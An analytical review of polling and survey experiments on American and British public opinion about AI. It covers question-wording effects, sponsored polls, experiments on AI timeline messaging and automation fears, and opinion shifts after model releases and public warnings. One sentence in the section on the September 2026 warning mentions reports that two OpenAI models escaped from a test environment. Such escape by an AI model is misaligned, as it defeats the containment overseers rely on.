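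The order of the questions can matter too. In a 1948 experiment, 37 percent of Americans said the United States should let communist reporters in when that question came first. The share rose to 73 percent when people were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because refusing would then have seemed unfair. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an American campaign group, lists a question on whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance by" developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. The next question is whether companies should have to prove that AI is safe before releasing it, so anyone who answered in that order already had nuclear weapons in mind.

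### Polls with a sponsor

Campaign groups commission polls partly to persuade politicians, so they have a reason to choose questions that will produce large majorities. For example, 63% said yes to Demand Progress's question about dangerous uses, but they only had to believe that AI "could" be dangerous, and the question gave them examples. In another poll, Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing a bill to stop states from regulating AI. It then asked how they would react if their own Democratic representative supported the bill, so the answers probably reflect opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI.

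Companies have the opposite incentive. An AI developer could ask whether America should "keep leading the world in AI that helps doctors cure disease" and would probably get a large majority too.

Some sponsored polls are better than these. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also asked voters to choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, can't explain that result because there was no single statement to agree with, although the pollster still chose the alternatives.

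Sponsored polls don't always produce more alarming results than independent ones. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found that 55 percent of voters in competitive Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19 percent were more excited about its growth. Pew found a wider gap among all adults, 52 percent to 9 percent, though it also offered a middle answer. How sponsors use their results is often a bigger problem. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI, said of the Institute's polling, "that's why we need AI legislation now". But people can be concerned about AI without supporting a particular bill or wanting one this year.

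### How to read a single AI poll

Politico's poll also asked about competition with other countries. According to Sputnik, 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind in AI if that was necessary to make the technology safer, and 37 percent would accept the risks to keep the country in the lead. A newspaper could report this as "Americans put AI safety ahead of winning the race".

The Politico poll's published margin of error is 2.2 points for a single percentage, but nearly four points for the gap between two answers. The six-point lead is probably not due to chance, but the margin covers only sampling error. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* ends with a note that wording and question order can also influence its poll results. Support for a pause differed by seven to ten points between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls,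 so a modest change in Politico's wording, such as naming China, might put the other side ahead.

About 20 percent of Politico's respondents chose neither side, and the 43 percent is not a majority. Their answers also depend on having to choose between the two goals. AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, and about 8 in 10 people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The two polls suggest that Americans care more about control than about competing with China, but that many hesitate when they have to give up one for the other.

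## Does telling people that advanced AI is near change what they want done?

Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but not whether forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive contribute to that view. To find out, researchers have shown randomly chosen people different texts about AI and then asked what they want governments to do. Warnings usually make people somewhat more worried, but change their policy preferences less reliably. The most direct test of telling people that advanced AI is near found no effect on those preferences.

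### An experiment with three dates

Construal level theory in psychology holds that people think about distant events abstractly and close ones concretely. An accountant who reads that AI could replace accountants in 2060 may think vaguely about the future of work. If the date is two years away, the same accountant may think about how to pay the mortgage. A near date should therefore cause more worry and, in turn, more support for government action.

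The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three groups that each read a short text. In every text, experts predicted that "transformative AI" could take over many kinds of jobs, including programming, clerical legal work, teaching and nursing. The texts differed only in the predicted year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and funding for AI research.

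In general, people who read that advanced AI would arrive sooner were no more worried about job loss than those given a later date, and no more supportive of basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups of readers, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes the rise in concern as modest and reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss when Menon and Zhang looked at each text separately. Construal level theory predicts that the earlier dates would have raised worry more.

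Reading about a near date for automation had little effect, but the texts hardly changed people's expectations of when it would happen. The experiment therefore can't show what people would want if they believed the date.

Small effects could also have gone undetected. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 610 people. On a question that splits opinion evenly, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to 5.6 percentage points between two groups of that size. A text that raised support for basic income from 50 to 53 percent would probably have appeared to have no effect.

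### Was 2060 easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. According to UC Merced, they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so other surveys have to serve as a rough check.

Some of those surveys are evidence against the idea. In the 2018 survey published by GovAI, the public gave advanced AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2026. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, the median guess was that human-level AI would arrive in five years. Anyone who held such views in March 2024 should have found 2030 believable and 2060 strangely late.

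Other surveys suggest that many people would have doubted the earlier dates. Only 13 percent of the Swedes surveyed by Fors Connolly and colleagues expected AI to match humans at every job within ten years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI doing day-long software tasks was 2037, and that is a much narrower achievement than replacing nurses and teachers. These results make it plausible that people dismissed 2026, but they don't show that people found 2060 convincing. Most of the Swedes said AI would never do every job, and those who disagreed mostly expected it well before 2060.

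It is also hard to see why 2060 would make people worry about their own jobs, since a participant aged 40 would be 76 by then. Participants might have been thinking about their children, or about jobs disappearing gradually before then.

The 2060 text may not have been more worrying than the other two. Suppose it raised the share of worried people by six percentage points and the others raised it by four each. If an effect had to reach about 5.6 points to be statistically significant, only the 2060 text would have a significant effect, but the two-point difference between the texts could easily be chance. The combined result is consistent with this, since it suggests that reading any of the texts increased concern a little. To show that 2060 was more worrying than 2026, researchers would have to compare those two groups with each other, not just with the control group.

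The theory's prediction about worry may also hold in other settings. Choi (2023) found that people saw greater risks from AI, but not greater benefits, when they read about its effects in the near future rather than the distant future.

### Warnings about automation

Zhang's three earlier experiments on automation became the paper *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2022). According to Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalization. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs.

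Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, note that Zhang's information changed people's beliefs about automation. That makes these experiments a better test of whether changing beliefs changes policy preferences than the experiment with three dates. Golin and Rauh call Zhang's policy results inconclusive, but their own experiment found effects.

In March and April 2022, researchers asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. About half of the workers then saw the average answer that people in similar jobs had given in a 2020 survey. The screen compared this figure with their own guess, using red if the figure was higher and green if it was lower. For example, a truck driver who had guessed 20 percent might learn that the figure for drivers was 50 percent.

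Workers tended to want more redistribution the more the figure they were given exceeded their own guess. A gap of 100 percentage points raised support by 0.22 standard deviations on an index that combined taxes, unemployment benefits and basic income. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the true effect could be tiny. Golin and Rauh at one point give the effect as 0.34, but that is their estimate for workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their guess. Those workers also wanted an average income tax rate four points higher, and put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. Workers with reassuring figures hardly changed their views on redistribution, and no group became noticeably more likely to plan on retraining.

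A 100-point gap is nearly impossible, because it means telling someone who sees no risk of losing their job that they are certain to lose it. A 30-point gap would imply an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed an effect that small, since chance can produce differences of around 0.11 standard deviations between groups of 610. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

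Golin and Rauh also show why a simple survey can exaggerate the influence of fear. Among workers who saw no figure, those with no fear of automation favored an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those who felt sure of losing their jobs favored about 33 percent. In the experiment, a 100-point gap raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points. Some workers probably didn't believe the figure they saw, but much of the 18-point difference may come from other ways fearful and confident workers differ.

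### Speeches about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

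In the control group, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
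| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly increased demand for government action, but people were less clear about what they wanted the government to do. All three statements increased support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. Since even the optimistic statement had this effect, simply reading about the subject may have led people to select more options. The difference was clearer for taxing robots, which people favored more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

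None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why political parties say so little about AI, because a party that raised the subject might shift opinion without gaining active supporters.

### Why do the results differ?

One possible explanation is personal relevance, since Golin and Rauh gave people a figure for their own occupation, while Menon and Zhang described a threat to workers in general. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues that also made the threat personal by showing workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation. Personal relevance may strengthen a message, but it evidently isn't necessary, since Battiston and colleagues changed opinion with statements about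 the whole economy that did not make readers more afraid of losing their own jobs.

The results also depend on which policies a study asks about. The videos in the experiment by Anelli and colleagues had no effect on support for traditional redistribution. Kuo and co-authors (2021) found that workers concerned about being replaced prefer policies that slow technological change. A researcher who asked such workers only about unemployment benefits could wrongly conclude that their fears had no political consequences. The choice of policies can't fully explain Menon and Zhang's result, because they did ask about limiting automation. They also found no effect on support for basic income and retraining, while Golin and Rauh found that alarming figures increased support for both.

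The content of the message seems more important. In Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, a politician predicted job losses and then promised to protect workers, so some readers may have agreed with the promise without changing their expectations about AI. Menon and Zhang's readers saw only a forecast. Golin and Rauh also mention an experiment by Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, in which people wanted more redistribution after reading a description of automation that emphasized fairness. An argument about fairness gives people a reason to support a policy, but a predicted date such as 2026 doesn't, because someone who opposes basic income may oppose it whenever AGI arrives.

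Messages also vary in strength. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used one-sentence descriptions of AI, some with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58 percent with no description, 59 percent with a positive one and 55 percent with one that mentioned the end of humanity. In May 2024, other researchers gave 3,165 Americans mock news articles of more than 400 words about AI's benefits or risks, and reported that the articles powerfully influenced beliefs about AI and support for developing it. To make sure people took in what they read, Battiston and colleagues required them to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. About four in ten made at least one mistake.

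Even a strong message that makes a risk feel close may not change policy preferences. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to spend about six minutes writing a story about their own future, with an AI system suggesting how to continue. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. In both experiments, the writers felt closer to the issue than people who read a story written by experts, and by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Their policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but by only 0.16 on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger shift on satellites because the subject is less polarizing, but they also changed the policy questions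 between the experiments, which could explain part of the difference.

Average demand for a policy can also stay the same when some people want more of it after reading a text and others want less. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concern, but it changed their demand for policy in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. Something similar may have happened in Menon and Zhang's experiment, since 2030 would have been alarmingly early for some readers and reassuringly late for others.

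Sample size probably explains as much of the variation in results as any of these differences do. Battiston and colleagues had about 2,700 people in each group that read a statement, enough to detect a change of 2.6 points. With groups of 610, they would probably have missed the effects of the optimistic and balanced statements on demand for intervention. Most of these results are consistent with short texts about AI and work typically shifting policy preferences by a few points, and by more when they recommend a policy. No experiment has yet shown that giving people only a date for advanced AI shifts their preferences by even a few points.

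### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Participants saw five of these headlines, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none.

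People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and 0.25 points in June. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. In the February experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction came from the May experiment, in which people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing (p = 0.051). They repeated the question in June with a larger sample and found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. Every group in the June experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered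 immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm, but it addresses only part of the critics' complaint. Survey respondents can give high ratings to both biased hiring software and human extinction, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Extinction stories could therefore crowd out other subjects in newsrooms and parliaments, even if readers still cared about those subjects as much as before.

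### Do everyday harms mobilize people better?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they may dismiss a message such as "everyone dies". They underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to AI.

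An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

The ranking is useful to a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement. It doesn't show that messages about jobs mobilize people or that messages about extinction fail to, because the study had no control group. If the jobs messages would persuade 12 percent of people to write to a politician and the extinction messages 11 percent, people asked to choose between them could still favor the jobs messages by a wide margin. Stating a preference is also easier than acting on it. In Battiston and colleagues'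 experiment, almost 43 percent of people said they intended to sign a petition and only about 3 percent did, although some may have lost interest because the link came at the very end of the survey.

Two findings also give reason to doubt that worries about jobs lead to political action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement was about jobs, and it did not make people more willing to sign.

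The psychological argument has weaknesses too. Trippenbach and colleagues consider stories about suicide highly engaging, even though these remind people of death as much as stories about extinction do. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned about catastrophe after reading the extinction headlines, so they didn't dismiss them. The argument also has trouble with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Trippenbach and colleagues list among the films that mobilized the public. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That distinction is reasonable, but it implies that campaigners can make an extinction threat vivid if they find the right comparison.

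Even a successful campaign about everyday harms might not achieve what people worried about extinction want. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for campaigning organizations, hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to broader measures against AI's risks. But a government could respond by banning companion chatbots for children, which would do little to slow the development of superintelligence.

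### Do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of showing people a single text, but Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then the groups no longer differed in their demand for government intervention (p = 0.80) or for any specific policy. The smaller sample could have hidden a difference of a few points, and Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had given people other things to think about. Still, the result suggests that the effect of a single statement wears off. Someone who sees a new AI forecast every week for a year might react differently, but no experiment has tested that.

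The control groups had also heard about AI before they took part, so these experiments measure the effect of adding one more text to what people already know. That effect may be shrinking. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Golin and Rauh's average was 35 percent over ten years, which is only about 8 percent over two years if the risk is spread evenly. Fear of automation may therefore have risen sharply since 2022, although people often give similar answers whatever period pollsters ask about.

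Menon and Zhang's participants read their texts in March 2024, when 2026 was nearly two years away and far fewer people had seen an AI agent do a colleague's work. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that should provide newer evidence on policy. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. Their questions cover AI regulation, redistribution, wealth taxes, and whether people opt in to improving their skills. They had posted no results at registration, and their design does not include a date for advanced AI.

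## Does public opinion move after model releases and public warnings?

Americans became much more concerned about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, and by one long-running measure they have stayed that way. By other measures, opinion of AI improved after 2023 but had worsened again by mid-2026. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic researcher's warning reached a very large audience, but the closest polls before and after it differ by only three points, which could be chance.

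The experiments in the previous section mostly tested one short text at a time. A model release or a viral warning reaches people through many headlines, posts and conversations, so its effect could be larger or last longer. Measuring that effect requires a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the event.

### One jump in six surveys

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers six surveys that asked US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

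| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (June 22–28) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point rise in concern in 2023 is far too large to be chance, and nothing in the previous two years pointed toward it. Most of the net change came from people with mixed feelings, whose share fell by ten points. Concern has since stayed within two points of its 2023 level, which is about as much as chance alone could produce between surveys of 5,000 people.

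The rise in concern doesn't quite line up with ChatGPT's release, the most obvious explanation. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* dates the earlier survey to December 2022, when ChatGPT was already out, so concern rose between then and the following summer. During those months people tried ChatGPT, newspapers covered AI far more than before, OpenAI released GPT-4, and technology leaders signed open letters about the dangers. A survey at each end of the period can't separate these influences.

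Figures on the same page suggest that the change happened because people with different levels of familiarity with AI became more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 to 47 percent among people who were very familiar with AI, and from 39 to 58 percent among the slightly familiar. The very familiar were less concerned both times, so if the publicity had only made more people familiar with AI, without changing how either group felt, overall concern would probably have fallen.

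Pew's question is about concern, so it can't show whether people also came to expect AGI sooner.

### What a yearly question can miss

Public opinion can change between yearly surveys and still look flat on a chart. Suppose a warning in mid-September raises concern by eight points, and half of the remaining effect disappears every two months. By late June, when Pew asks its question again, only about 0.3 points would be left, too little to show on the chart.

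Changes in different groups can also cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among young adults has kept rising. The national level of concern was the same in 2023 and 2026, so concern among other adults probably fell slightly.

Pew's answers don't measure strength of feeling either, so someone who was mildly uneasy about AI in 2023 and is furious now would have given the same answer both times. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

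### Series that moved later

Surveys by Bentley University and Gallup show a different trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 would be well beyond chance even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents. The 2026 figure comes from May, before the September warnings, so they can't have caused the rise.

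Gallup and Pew each found almost the same figure in 2026 as in 2023, but their results differ for the years in between, perhaps because their questions measure different things. A person can come to think that AI's benefits roughly balance its harms, as many of Gallup's respondents apparently did by 2025, and still be more concerned than excited.

In Gallup's polling, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. That share began rising while the national figure was still below its 2023 level.

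Several other poll series also became more negative. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026, while the share who think it will do more to help fell from 22 to 14 percent. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports a slower rise in worry about the increased use of AI, from 68 percent in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll to 73 percent in June 2026.

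Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports surveys that asked people to choose between a statement about AI's risks, such as job loss and privacy, and one about its potential. The share choosing risks rose from about 33 to 49 percent, while the share choosing potential fell from about 52 to 43 percent. The text dates the first survey to 2020, but a note under one of the charts suggests August 2023. If the 2020 date is right, much of the rise could have come in the months after ChatGPT's release, as in Pew's series, but if the 2023 date is right, all of it came later.

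Opinion hardly moved in at least one series of polls. YouGov (2024) asked Americans to pick words for their feelings about AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 49 percent "concerned" and 40 percent "skeptical". When YouGov asked again at the start of April 2026, each figure was within two points of its earlier level.

British opinion has become more negative too. The UK's official statistics office asks adults whether AI will benefit them (ONS, 2026). The share who disagreed rose from 14 percent in November 2023 to 20 percent in August 2025 and 27 percent in June 2026, while the share who agreed barely changed over the whole period, from 38 to 36 percent. King's College London (2026) found a smaller change. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026.

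### Explanations other than media stories

**Using AI.** Regular users of AI are much more positive about it than everyone else, which is evidence against the idea that people soured on AI because they tried it. In early 2025, YouGov found that 17 percent of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 50 percent of people who didn't. If a tenth of the population had started using AI weekly and adopted the views of existing users, the national share expecting a negative impact would have fallen by about three points. In AP-NORC's surveys, use and pessimism both rose.

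New users may not resemble the enthusiasts who started early. NHPR's *Poll* (2026) reports a New Hampshire survey in which the share of workers using AI at work rose from 44 to 59 percent between October and May. Some of the new users presumably had little choice. Over the same months, optimism about AI's effect on medical care fell from 57 to 53 percent. So being required to use AI might turn people against it, though use alone doesn't seem to.

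The evidence for the jobs explanation is better. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked employed Americans three times whether they are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24 percent in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026. Gallup's measure of harm also fell and then rose.

The age pattern fits as well. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year, the largest rise in any age group. The share who believed AI does more harm than good also rose most in this group. But expected job losses probably don't explain the earlier improvement. In 2025, the share of all adults who saw more harm than good was nine points lower than in 2023, but the share who expected job losses dipped by only two points, to 73 percent.

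Media coverage can also affect how much people fear for their jobs. An accountant may worry because their firm has stopped hiring, or because they read a chief executive's prediction about white-collar work. A weak job market can make AI seem more threatening than it is. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that about one in three adults thought AI could put their job at risk, although the wider evidence on whether AI is currently causing unemployment is inconclusive.

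Americans turned against data centers in early 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March in tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey from those months, found that 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them.

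That was shortly before Gallup's May survey, so the dispute could have contributed to the rise in perceived harm. But YouGov asked about feelings toward AI right after the turn and found them almost unchanged since 2024. People can object to higher electricity bills without changing their minds about the technology. Local disputes in Ohio or Virginia also can't explain why British adults became more pessimistic.

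In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending humanity has split along political lines. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the liberal share had risen by 19 points and the conservative share had hardly changed. Many of the same warnings were available to both groups, so something else must have affected how they responded. Liberals may have come to associate AI with an administration and executives they distrust.

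But AI was still one of the less partisan subjects in early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have handled various issues better than President Trump. The share who said she would have handled AI regulation better was 65 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. That gap was large, but it was the smallest for any issue in the survey, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were around 75 points. Republicans also became more wary in some respects. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in Gallup's surveys, the largest decline of any political group.

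### Polls on either side of an event

Most pollsters ask about AI only once or twice a year, so few surveys fall just before and just after a release or a warning. Reuters and Ipsos began asking about AI's impact on society in March 2026. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) gives their August and September results, which the table shows beside the closest comparisons for earlier events.

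| Event | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first months and the open letters of 2023 | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (summer 2023) |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | AI's impact on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024) | 40% (early 2025) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
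| Anthropic resignation, September 8, 2026 | AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August) | 39% (September 17–20) |

The six-point rise around DeepSeek is probably real, because with about 1,100 people in each poll, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model, briefly drove down American technology stocks, but it is hard to see why a cheaper chatbot would convince Americans that AI is bad for society. President Trump also took office that January, with prominent technology executives at the inauguration, and the rise may have more to do with those events.

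The two surveys before and after GPT-5's release are a year apart, so comparing them rules out a large, lasting change in general concern but doesn't show what happened in August 2025 itself. The Reuters/Ipsos question covers the model releases of spring and summer 2026 a little better. None of its earlier results was higher than September's 39 percent.

Changes in public attention are also hard to date. Questions about how much people have heard about AI are of limited use, because nearly everyone has now heard something and another week of headlines will hardly change the figures. In early 2026, 78 percent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In early 2025, YouGov found that 90 percent knew at least a little about it, much the same as in March 2024, although the share who used AI tools had risen from 51 to 59 percent.

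Web searches respond faster, but a spike can have several causes. For example, Trippenbach and colleagues linked a rise in searches for "AI regulation" to news stories about suicides, though GPT-5 was released in the same month.

### Did the alarm of 2023 last?

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race offers some evidence on how long a warning affects people. On April 3, 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about this possibility, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. That November, 43 percent of YouGov's 1,989 respondents were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 percent were concerned in a survey of 1,110 adults a year later, which used the same question wording.

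The three-point drop in 2023 is close to what chance could produce, but the ten-point drop over 20 months is not. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that the question's wording probably biases the answers. That argument is a good reason to doubt the 46 percent figure, but a bias that was the same in every survey wouldn't produce a decline.

YouGov did not ask the question in these words before the letter, so nobody can tell how much of the concern in April the letter caused. The late 2024 survey also included other questions about AI, which may have affected respondents' answers to this one. Still, fear of extinction apparently faded while the general concern in Pew's surveys did not. One possible reason is that people encounter AI at work and at school every day, which keeps ordinary worries fresh, whereas fear of extinction fades unless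 someone repeats the warning.

### The warning of September 8, 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. Two days later, the post had over 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). Lichtenberg compares it with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which reached about one million in 48 hours.

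Coxon was less senior than Leike and said little that was new, so the argument itself can't explain why Coxon's audience was some 25 times larger. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had prepared people to listen. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

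View counts measure attention and don't show how many people changed their minds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited 142 million views and said the previous 36 hours showed how fast politics and public opinion were moving. But one person can account for several views, many viewers live outside the United States, and some scroll past without reading.

The Reuters/Ipsos polls are a better test. Between August and September, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the change is roughly 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

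This doesn't show that the warning had no effect. Suppose a fifth of American adults saw the post and one in ten of them newly decided that AI was harmful. The national figure would rise by two points, and Reuters and Ipsos would need to survey about 4,500 people in each poll to distinguish a change that small from sampling error. The August starting point may also already include some people's reactions to events in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about slowing development after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment.

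The question is also about AI's impact now. A reader persuaded by Coxon that superintelligence could kill everyone in 2030 might still think AI is doing more good than harm in 2026. In the September poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, but about half were unsure whether AI's impact was positive or negative, or gave no answer.

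## What do policymakers believe about AI timelines, and who told them?

Surveys provide very little evidence about when policymakers expect advanced AI. Better evidence comes from a handful of cases in which someone traced an official's statement about AI to a source. Many of those cases involve company executives or former employees of AI companies. Officials who believe that advanced AI is near can still favor different policies, such as slowing AI down or racing China to build it.

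### What surveys of officials measured

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The clearest change was among Republicans, who moved toward majority support for government regulation of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also benefits for innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

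Hatz and colleagues did not ask officials when they expected AGI to arrive. An official who came to favor regulation after a year of headlines about superintelligence could have given the same answers as one who did so after a constituent lost money to a cloned voice. The shift toward regulation also came at about the same time as the 14-point jump in concern in Pew's national surveys, so local officials may have been reacting to the same events as everyone else.

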